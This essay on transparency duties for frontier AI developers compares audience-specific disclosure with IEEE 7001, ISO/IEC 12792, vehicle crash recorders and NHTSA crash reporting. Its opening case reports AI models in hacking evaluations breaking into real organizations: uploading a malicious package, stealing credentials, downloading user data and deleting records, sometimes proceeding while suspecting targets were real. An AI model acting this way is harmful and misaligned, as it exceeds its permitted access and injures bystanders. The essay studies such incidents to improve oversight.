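# Transparency obligations for frontier AI developers, matched to users, regulators, auditors and accident investigators

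## Why different audiences need different disclosures

Transparency obligations for frontier AI developers are duties to disclose what an AI model can do, how its maker tested it and what has gone wrong with it. Some of these duties are law and others are company promises. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these developers by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and some add a revenue test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds often imperfect but necessary. The audiences for these disclosures range from chatbot users to accident investigators, and the same document rarely serves both.

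One accident from 2026 illustrates how these audiences' needs differ. In July, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests of their hacking ability. It had started looking after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened. In one case, a model named Claude Mythos 5 was told to break into a fictional company. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment from an outside contractor, Irregular, gave it access. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems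 installed and ran it, including one that belonged to a security company. The hidden code copied that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems.

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April.

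The organizations whose credentials the model had stolen needed to know before anyone else, because stolen credentials work until somebody changes them. The useful disclosure for them was a list of what the model had taken and which systems it had accessed, sent within hours of discovery. These organizations were bystanders, so a rule that requires disclosure only to a developer's customers would miss them.

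A user of Claude has a narrower question, which is whether the product they are using could do this to them or to someone else. The answer can be short, and it should come before the user next gives the model anything valuable. In July Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. When it tested this for a fuller assessment in September, it found that the filters on one released model would have stopped all three incidents, but those in the automatic mode of its coding product would have stopped only two.

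A regulator has to decide whether to intervene, and with which companies. One badly configured test is mostly the company's problem, but it would be an industry-wide problem if other developers were renting similar environments from the same contractor. The regulator would then want to know within days, in a form it can compare with other companies' reports.

An auditor checks whether the company's procedures do what the company claims, and can take weeks or months, ideally finishing before the next model is released. In this case, the obvious procedure to test was the company's search for incidents. Anthropic had scanned 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation, its staff found a set of runs that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

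An accident investigator has to find out why an incident happened, which requires more disclosure. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that interpretation for Mythos 5. Its researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence as real. The researchers also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the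 time either way. Nobody could have learned this from the transcript alone, so an investigator also needs the network logs and a working copy of the same version of the model. Someone has to preserve this material from the first day, even though the findings may take months.

Each of these groups is an audience, a group with its own use for information about an AI system. A disclosure tier is the depth of information that a company must give one audience, defined specifically enough for a checker to mark it as present or absent. Both ideas are based in large part on IEEE 7001, a robotics standard with a separate scale for each audience. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft standard in *IEEE P7001*.

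### Publication, access and verification

People use "transparency" for three different acts. A company can publish a document for anyone to read, or it can give a named party access to material it keeps from everyone else. Someone outside the company can also verify a claim by testing whether it is true.

Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report and gave a private version, along with a large amount of other unpublished data, to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had only published the redacted version, readers would have had only the company's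 own account of these risks.

A developer can also publish information without giving outsiders the access to check it, or give that access without publishing all the evidence. Anthropic published its July post without an outside check, and itself revised the central explanation within weeks. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so the public got METR's top-level conclusions and only part of the grounds for them.

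Verification can also rest on very little evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing. "METR has reviewed the risk report" would accurately describe both this review and the far deeper one on automated research, so readers learn very little from that statement unless they are also told what the reviewers saw.

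Bommasani and colleagues base their recommendations on the phrase "trust but verify". Companies publish to standards that policymakers set, and outsiders then check the safety claims. I think this order is sound enough to adopt. They cite tobacco as a warning, because the suppression of independent research left consumers to choose without the evidence.

### When disclosure changes anything

A disclosure can be public and accurate but still useless. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the fullest account of why, comparing eighteen disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to corporate accounts. It examines "targeted transparency", in which a government compels organizations to publish standardized, comparable facts about particular products or practices to reduce a particular risk.

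Such a policy works through a cycle. People notice and understand the new information and choose differently because of it. The organizations that disclosed it notice the changed choices and improve their practices, which reduces the risk. If any step fails, the cycle stops. Behavior can also change in the wrong direction, as when a shopper reads a label, switches to cookies with less sugar and ends up eating more fat.

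Whether the cycle starts depends on three properties of the information. It has to be valuable to the recipient, so the recipient needs a real choice to make. It has to fit how people already decide, arriving at the right time and place. And it has to be comprehensible. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but one study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Even a worker who understood all of it might be unable to change jobs or persuade the manager to use a different chemical.

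Their leading example of success is the rollover rating for cars. After 271 people died in accidents involving defective tires and top-heavy sport utility vehicles, Congress required each new model to be rated from one to five stars for its tendency to roll over. A buyer could compare two cars in seconds. In 2001, thirty models earned one or two stars and one earned four. By 2005, only one model had as few as two stars, and twenty-four had four. Publicity around the deaths must explain some of the improvement, and regulators changed the test in 2004, so the two years are not strictly comparable. Still, carmakers did introduce stability control faster, as the theory predicts.

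Later research has weakened the evidence for another of their successes. Los Angeles County makes restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window, and early research credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original finding in a reply with the same title, but reported that the decline is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. This concession is serious because Ho and colleagues point to a record salmonella outbreak in the same region. A letter in a window is about as easy to understand and act on as information gets, so although Fung and colleagues' conditions look necessary for disclosure to work, they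 do not guarantee that it will.

Drinking water reports in the United States show how disclosure can fail. In 1993 a microbe in Milwaukee's water supply made some 400,000 people ill, and Congress responded in 1996 by requiring water authorities to report contaminants to their customers. The reports were written in technical language and were up to a year out of date, and customers could not use them to compare cities. In Washington, D.C., officials knew for years that lead was getting into the water, while the city's reports misled customers by assuring them that it was safe. The reports did not cover contaminants that entered the water after it left the filtration plant, and the lead came from the pipes.

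Fung and colleagues wrote about disclosure to the public, but their reasoning also applies to disclosures that only a regulator sees. A user can respond by switching products, while a regulator may be able to order a change. A regulator can also handle more technical detail, but an agency with no staff who can interpret a test result is in much the same position as the worker with the data sheet.

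### Reasons to withhold

A developer has four legitimate reasons not to publish everything and let each audience take what it needs. How much each reason matters depends on the audience.

Protecting trade secrets matters most when a disclosure is public, because competitors can read it. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, though someone worried about the pace of AI development could also give it as a safety reason. Trade secrecy gives a developer little reason to withhold information from a regulator that has a legal duty of confidentiality and doesn't sell models. The case for withholding it from an auditor who also works for rival developers falls somewhere in between.

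Security is a different case because publishing the details can endanger the organizations with the strongest claim to them. In July, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations its models had entered, but promised METR all of them. Those organizations needed the details immediately to fix the vulnerabilities. Once they have done so, there is much less reason for secrecy, so a rule can reasonably let a company withhold details at first and require it to publish them later.

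In another of the July incidents, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. The September account added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The concern here is privacy. The people in those records have a good claim to know what happened to their own data, but no claim to see anyone else's. An investigator needs to know how much data the model took and how it did so, but usually doesn't need the names.

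The last reason is that a sufficiently detailed record of a dangerous test can serve as instructions for misuse. Bommasani and colleagues list cyberattacks and biological and chemical attacks among the harms that people might deliberately cause with these models. The risk of misuse seems a weak objection to publishing the transcript of the PyPI incident, since the models had used basic techniques, and Anthropic did release it. It would be a strong objection to publishing a model's correct answers to questions about making a pathogen more transmissible. The public can still learn that the model passed the test, and a vetted evaluator can see the questions and answers.

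All four reasons for redaction are open to abuse, because the party invoking them is often the only one who knows what was removed. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous fact or an embarrassing one. METR's terms with Anthropic partly addressed this by allowing METR to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on the missing material. Such disclosure protects readers only when someone independent has seen the unredacted version.

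So a disclosure rule has to specify who receives which information, when they receive it, and who checks it. Engineers and regulators had to answer these questions for robots and automated vehicles before anyone asked them about frontier models.

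## IEEE 7001, a robotics standard with a separate scale for each audience

IEEE 7001 is a standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is to each of five audiences. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international association of engineers, approved the project in December 2016 and labeled the draft P7001. It published the finished standard on March 4, 2022, and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022).

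IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) traces the project to a principle in IEEE's ethical guidelines, that the basis of an autonomous system's decision "should always be discoverable". The chair of the working group, Alan Winfield, is a professor of robotics, and the 2021 paper on the draft takes its examples from robots. The standard also covers chatbots, medical diagnosis software and anything else that can make decisions itself in response to some input, along with the training data of systems that learn.

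Winfield and colleagues found no agreed definition of transparency, so they wrote one for the standard. Under their definition, transparency means that a system, or the people who designed it, passes information to a stakeholder, the standard's word for a member of an audience. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. Because the definition includes designers, development records count as well as anything the machine can display. The form must also suit the stakeholder, so source code can be transparent to a certifier but not to the product's user.

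The five audiences are users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Regulators belong with the certifiers, since both need evidence that a system is safe and fit for its purpose. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, which describes the published version, calls the last group by a broader name, "expert advisors in administrative actions or litigation". A separate scale for bystanders is useful because the companies that Anthropic's models broke into were bystanders.

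### Levels that are either present or absent

Each audience has a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. Transparency is not a physical quantity that can be measured, like energy consumption, so the working group looked at what makes the difference for each audience. For example, whether an accident investigator can draw up a detailed timeline or cannot discover what happened at all depends on things such as whether the machine kept a log. Each level from 1 to 5 therefore requires one property of the system, and an assessor only has to judge whether that property is visibly present. Five levels were a compromise between a reasonably fine scale and one on which neighboring levels differ noticeably.

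This approach makes the scale much easier to enforce, because two assessors should agree on whether a robot has a time-stamped log, even if they might disagree on whether it is "fairly transparent".

The 2021 paper has the user and investigator scales in a shortened version for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
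| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualization or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech | The same log in an open or industry standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
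| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualize the log |

At user level 3, for example, someone can ask a care robot why it has just moved a chair. At level 4, they can ask what it would do if they fell down, and after enough questions like this they can predict how it will behave in new situations.

A designer can reach a higher user level without meeting the lower ones. An interactive simulation may serve the same purpose as a manual, so a company can supply either or both, and an assessment lists every user level that the system meets. The investigator levels are cumulative because each one adds something to the same record. A robot's reasons for braking are not much use unless the log also shows that it braked, when it braked and what its sensors detected. An assessment therefore needs only one number for investigators, since a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3.

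In 2021 level 3 for investigators was hard to reach because no standard log format existed for robots in general, though carmakers had one for event data recorders, the devices that store what a vehicle did around a crash. Level 4 is hard because the recorder must also log the robot's reasons. This requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's ordinary programming interface does not normally expose.

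The published user scale differs a little from the table. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the scale from an August 2021 draft and reports no changes in the final text that mattered for the study. Level 1 now requires only "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation", rather than a manual. Level 5, which the draft left undefined, is now a continuous explanation of the system's behavior that adapts to the user's needs and context. The drafters also replaced "honest" with "truthful" in the definition of transparency. This could matter because a company can honestly report something that turns out to be false, as Anthropic may have done in its first explanation of its July incidents.

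### The public, certifiers and lawyers

Winfield and colleagues describe the other three scales more briefly, mostly through examples. Level 1 for the public follows the proposed Turing Red Flag law, under which designers should make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Level 2 adds information about data, such as visible cues to where the sensors are and a public explanation of what the system stores and why. A robot may well record bystanders without their consent.

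Certifiers need evidence of verification, which tests whether a system behaves safely and correctly, and of validation, which tests whether it is fit for its purpose. At the lowest level, the manufacturer provides documents showing how it did both, including at least a technical specification. At level 3, it also provides a high-level model or simulation of the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything certifiers would need to repeat the tests themselves. For a system that learns, this includes details of what the training data contained and where they came from.

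The lawyers' scale is mostly about the company. Level 1 is certified quality management, level 2 an ethical risk assessment of the product, level 3 a process of ethical governance, and level 4 complete audit trails for all of these. Lawyers also use the information given to users, certifiers and investigators, and they especially need to be able to interpret an investigator's findings.

### A teddy bear and a hospital cleaner

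Companies can use the scales to score an existing system, in a System Transparency Assessment, or to set the levels a new design must meet, in a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the assessment on a fictional toy, RoboTED, and the specification on a cleaning robot from a fictional company, nextVac.

RoboTED is a Wi-Fi-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes, and motorized limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might trip over it, become addicted to it or come to believe that it cared about them, and that both child and parents might trust it too much. Weak security put images and voice clips at risk. The bear also kept no log, which made investigating an accident nearly impossible. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added a log.

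| Audience | Levels RoboTED meets | Levels nextVac requires |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

RoboTED's levels for users are based on an interactive online guide and a manual that warns parents about addiction, deception and over-trust. The bear announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It is certified under a European safety standard for electric toys, and its makers can show certifiers how they validated it and give lawyers the ethical risk assessment. Without the new log, it would presumably score 0 for investigators. If the bear told a child something harmful, the log would show an investigator what the microphone picked up and what the bear replied, but not why the chatbot produced that reply.

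nextVac makes vacuum robots for homes and wants to sell a new one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It visits some of them to discuss their cleaning needs, then writes the transparency specification, and only then a first product specification, which goes through an ethical risk assessment. It repeats the process until it has a product that is feasible and deals with the risks. Most of the levels it settles on are higher than the teddy bear's. Certifiers get a simulation of the robot, the log includes high-level decisions but no personal data, and lawyers get full audit trails.

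The most useful part of the specification is its reasons for not requiring more transparency. Users do not need the "why" and "what if" functions, because the robot has only a few behaviors and indicates them with lights and sounds. Investigators do not need visualization tools or logged reasons for the robot's actions, because the behaviors are few and the robot does not learn. An outsider could check these claims and see what would overturn them. For example, if nextVac later sold a cleaner that learned, it would lose much of its argument for not logging reasons.

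### Who decides how much is enough

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. Winfield and colleagues observe that robots typically come with a user manual, which meets level 1 for users, so most robots on sale complied before the standard existed. The drafters accept that saying "system x is compliant" would be misleading, and they want companies to give the level for every audience instead. They think the minimum might be adequate for a harmless product in a limited setting.

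This is a fair reply, but it depends on companies choosing not to use the short version. The statement "METR has reviewed the risk report" had the same defect. A regulator borrowing from the standard would do better to drop the word "compliant" and require the full set of scores.

The standard also sets no minimum levels for particular kinds of product. Companies choose their own levels using an ethical risk assessment. Winfield and colleagues, who point to the British standard BS 8611 for this assessment, expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels. Leaving the choice open makes sense, because one document could hardly fix the right level for toys, cars and loan software. But in the nextVac example, the company that would have to pay for a better log also decides whether it needs one. A regulator applying such scales to AI developers would have to set minimum levels itself or get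 someone outside the company to review the risk assessment. It would also have to add deadlines, which the levels in the 2021 paper lack.

Some levels were beyond the state of the art when the working group wrote them. The group had debated whether to describe good existing practice or to stretch designers, and chose to stretch them. Well-designed systems would already meet Level 1 or could easily do so, while some higher levels would depend on unfinished research. In 2021 that was true of the "why" and "what if" functions and of the higher levels of verification for systems that learn. Winfield and colleagues argue that an assessment is still worth doing, perhaps especially so, when it exposes gaps that nobody can yet fill. That seems right, because a buyer or regulator can at least learn from a low score what is missing. The drafters had also become more optimistic by the later version,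 in which, as quoted by Schor and colleagues, they judged all the levels "to be technically feasible".

Chatbots have since changed this objection. Any of them will answer "why did you just do that?" fluently, so an assessor who checked only for the function would award level 3. But the definition requires a truthful answer, and a reply alone doesn't show that the answer is truthful. The drafters had disagreed about a version of this problem. Some information, such as a log, comes without interpretation, whereas a system-generated explanation is an interpretation and may contain errors or bias. The investigator scale always includes the raw log, so investigators can check the reasons against it. Users have no such protection, because a designer can give them only the "why" function.

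Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which tools for explaining a model left people overconfident in it. They worry that this may contribute to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right. They list this as an open question and offer no specific remedy beyond their general one, an ethical risk assessment, which identified over-trust as a hazard for RoboTED. They recommend the same assessment when transparency conflicts with privacy, for example if the bear's explanations revealed personal information about the child who owned it.

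A warning in the manual seems a weak defense against a persuasive explanation. The drafters want user transparency to help people place the right amount of confidence in a robot and predict what it will do. An assessor could test this by checking whether people predict the system's behavior better after hearing its explanations, but none of the user levels includes such a test.

### What designers made of the user levels

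Schor and colleagues tested the user levels with people who build autonomous systems. Between September and December 2021 they surveyed 40 designers, including engineers and product managers, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one level in one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, either a video site moderating its creators' content or a lender scoring loan applicants. The standard's drafters recommended levels 1 to 3 for both scenarios. Only four of the 22 interviewees found the level they saw appropriate, while 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions and seven did not find it appropriate.

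One software engineer, shown level 1, said it did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. Asked to judge whether they had provided accessible information, the engineer replied, "Nope, can't answer that question". This is a serious problem for a standard whose levels are meant to be plainly present or absent. That test works less well for information whose value depends on the reader than it does for a log.

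Another interviewee thought that someone refused a loan would mainly want to know how to improve their credit score, and would only be frustrated by an explanation that left this out. Fung and colleagues' work on disclosure leads to the same conclusion. The software engineer also imagined a malicious colleague who had several reasons for refusing a loan and chose to explain the most offensive one, which could still meet the level.

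The designers did not find each level harder to provide than the last either, although the drafters expected that this would typically be the case. Half of the 32 who rated level 2, interactive training material, called it difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. As expected, the fewest designers called level 1 difficult (6 of 32) and the most called level 5 difficult (26 of 32).

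The sample is small and mostly European, and the interviews took place before IEEE published the standard. They also recorded what designers thought users needed, which may not be what users would say. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asked several stakeholder groups directly about generative AI. For each group, it calculated the gap between how important people found each of 13 transparency features and how available they thought it was. Participants also ranked the features for a low-stakes task and then for a higher-stakes one specific to their role. A standards body could use this method to decide what each level should contain, instead of relying on a working group's judgment.

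### Use since 2022

Winfield and colleagues named two signs of success for their standard: people would apply it to real systems, and it would lead to narrower standards for fields such as vehicles and healthcare, with numbers like 7001.1. IEEE lists no current projects for the working group, so that group is not developing the narrower standards.

There is little evidence of people applying IEEE 7001. Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, had 146 people visit a mock hardware store staffed by a humanlike robot. For the 21 people in the "transparency" condition, they put up explanatory signs that followed the standard. One of the researchers, Oskar von Stryk, also co-wrote the standard, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). The study shows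 that the standard can guide the wording of a sign, but it did not assess an autonomous system, because a hidden operator controlled the robot throughout.

Otherwise the standard mostly appears in lists. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a review of standards that could help to judge whether a system is trustworthy. *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists it as one of three technical standards for companies to consider under the UK's AI principles. IEEE describes it as a complement to its own certification program for AI ethics. None of these is an example of a manufacturer publishing scores for a product on sale.

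Low uptake is only weak evidence against the design of the levels. Of the 22 people Schor and colleagues interviewed, 18 used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see, and 10 did not seem to know what an official standard was. Few companies are likely to assess themselves against IEEE 7001 unless a customer or regulator asks them to.

### ISO/IEC 12792, a list of what to disclose

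ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered 12792, is organized by type of information instead of by audience. Two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published it jointly in November 2025, and it became a European standard the same month. It classifies what a company might disclose about an AI system under four headings:

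- **Context:** effects on society and the environment, including labor practices.
- **System:** intended purposes, capabilities, limitations, uses to rule out, logging, and access to internal elements.
- **Model:** how the developers built it, its hardware and computing costs, the data behind it and how correctly it works.
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, their biases and limitations, and how someone maintains them.

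A separate clause covers the needs of different stakeholders. ISO/IEC gives two examples in the introduction to its 2024 draft: a customer deciding whether a system suits their situation, and an auditor checking whether it meets requirements.

Separate headings for models and datasets suit general-purpose AI better than IEEE 7001's focus on whole systems, because many products can run on one model. Several systems can also reuse one dataset, which is the reason the 2024 ISO/IEC draft gives for its dataset heading. By the final draft of May 2025, ISO/IEC had also added a clause on constraints on disclosure. IEEE 7001 largely leaves conflicts between transparency and security or privacy to each company's risk assessment and existing security standards.

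ISO/IEC 12792, however, is a taxonomy and sets no minimum level of disclosure. It is meant to help people identify the information they need and to give them a common vocabulary for it, so a company could use every term correctly and still disclose very little. IEEE 7001 has the opposite weakness, because an assessor can check for a manual but has little guidance on what a good one contains. Someone drafting a disclosure tier for an AI developer could reasonably take the list of contents from ISO/IEC 12792, and the audiences and the depth of disclosure for each from IEEE 7001.

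## Crash recorders and crash reports for automated vehicles

Unlike IEEE 7001, which is voluntary for robot makers, the rules for makers of automated vehicles are binding. United Nations regulations specify what a car must record, a US order requires companies to report certain crashes within days, and a UK law provides for inspectors who find out why crashes happen. These rules serve investigators and regulators best, while the public mostly gets a reduced version of what the regulator receives.

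### What a crash recorder stores

A car's event data recorder saves only a few seconds of data around a crash. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, sets the minimum contents of this data in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). The recorder keeps overwriting a temporary memory until something triggers it to save the contents. The usual trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but the recorder also saves the data when an airbag or a pedestrian-protection device deploys.

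The recorder stores the car's speed, pedal and steering readings, and whether functions such as adaptive cruise control were active, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. From the moment of impact, it records the change in velocity 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. It also records who was wearing a seat belt and when each airbag fired. It must be able to store at least three events, survive standard crash tests, and be impossible to switch off.

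The regulation excludes audio, video, location, date, time and information about the driver. These exclusions protect privacy, but the remaining data may show that a car was traveling at 60 km/h and that nobody braked, without showing what was in front of it. This gap is tolerable when a human was driving, because investigators can often ask the driver.

After a crash involving an automated vehicle, investigators first need to know whether the software was driving. Germany has required a recorder for this purpose since 2017, to help settle who was liable. UNECE also requires one in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on highways while the driver stays ready to take over. The regulation's recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, logs events.

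| | Event data recorder (Regulation 160) | Data storage system (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves an entry | Around a crash | Whenever a listed event happens, with or without a crash |
| Main contents | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belts, airbags | Changes of control, emergency maneuvers, collisions, serious failures |
| Time | Relative to the crash | Date and time, accurate to within a second |
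| Software version | Not on the list | Identifiable for every event |

The log also records the reasons for some events. For example, if the system asked the driver to take over, the entry shows whether the reason was a fault, an unbuckled seat belt or a driver who seemed unavailable. These reasons are close to the high-level decisions that IEEE 7001 requires at level 3 for investigators, but the log doesn't include the sensor data required at level 2.

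Investigators can read the two records together, because the log's entries from the last 30 seconds before a crash must be retrievable through the same port as the crash recorder's data. Where privacy law forbids giving the date and time, the readout shows the interval between each entry and the crash instead. The regulation also prevents the lane keeping system from switching on unless its recorder is working, a condition worth adopting elsewhere.

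On June 24, 2026, UNECE adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation again requires vehicles to carry a data storage system, and UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposed amendment to the draft that would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. These images would show what was in front of the car, which the older recorder's data does not.

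### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, who chaired the IEEE 7001 working group, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They argued that without one, investigators could not find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and nobody could be held responsible.

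In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for black boxes in social robots, such as those that keep people company or help them at home. The black box, which can be a separate device or software, securely records what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what its control system decided. It is meant for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

A robot's black box differs from a car's crash recorder mainly because it records continuously, rather than saving data only when a sudden change in speed triggers it. A care robot could hurt someone by failing to call for help, and no change in speed would mark the moment. Continuous recording would capture that failure, but it would also capture a vulnerable person's daily life at home, so someone would have to decide how long to keep the data and who could read it.

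If a neural network makes the robot's decisions, as with RoboTED's chatbot, the log will not show why it made them. Logs of AI agents have the same limitation. A log would still help an investigator a great deal, because the sequence of inputs and actions rules out many explanations.

Winfield and colleagues call a black box essential for autonomous systems, and they give equal weight to the trusted procedures of air accident investigation, which they credit with helping to make flying so safe. UNECE leaves access to the recorder's data to national law, so the recorder's usefulness depends on what each country requires companies to report and whom it allows to investigate.

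### The US crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. At first, companies had to report serious crashes within a day (FleetOwner, *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting*, 2021). They now have five days under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

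The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. For both, the order covers a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A company therefore still has to report a crash if its software handed control back just before the impact.

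| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to a hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

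The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's complaint. The company must report even if it has not verified the allegation. It can leave gaps in the first report, but if it learns something materially new about a crash in a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

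Crash reports take relatively little time to prepare. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that each report takes two hours, half of it an engineer's time. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies, or roughly 175 hours of work per company. This suggests that incident reporting could also be manageable for AI developers, although establishing what an AI model did may take longer than establishing that a vehicle crashed.

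In response to comments on the order, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, figures for miles driven or independent verification of companies' reports. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism and argued that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. This argument is persuasive for the first report but less so for later updates, since a check two months after a crash would not delay anything. NHTSA does compare the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, and it investigates some crashes itself.

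Because the reports lack mileage figures, nobody can use them alone to rank companies by safety. A company with more crashes may have more cars on the road. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, some cars send crash data to their manufacturer almost immediately, while the makers of others may never hear about a crash unless the owner complains. A company that monitors its cars well can therefore also look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

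### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. It removes personal information, including the exact day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

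The order requires companies to keep these requests narrow. They must bracket the specific passages of the narrative they want to hide and send a supporting letter. But NHTSA keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on a properly filed request, so the redaction takes effect before the agency decides whether it is justified.

Tesla used all three exceptions after two fatal crashes in October 2025 (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). In Florida and Arizona, Tesla cars had stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit them, killing both drivers. The public reports showed that driver assistance was on and that the cars were at 0 mph, but not why they had stopped. Reporters at the news site Electrek had to work out for themselves which redacted reports described these crashes. By November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) were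 reporting further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and asking what the public could learn from such records.

NHTSA can still investigate because it can read the redacted fields, but the redactions keep a Tesla owner from finding out whether their own car runs the same software as the car that crashed. A detailed narrative might contain a trade secret. It is much harder to see what a competitor would gain from a one-word answer about whether a car was within its intended operating conditions.

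### UK inspectors who do not assign blame

NHTSA looks for defects and can also penalize companies, so an engineer who explains a mistake to the agency may be helping to build a case against their employer. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates these jobs. It provides for inspectors who investigate automated vehicle incidents in order to understand and reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. They have legal powers to enter premises, demand information and examine evidence, and obstructing them is an offense.

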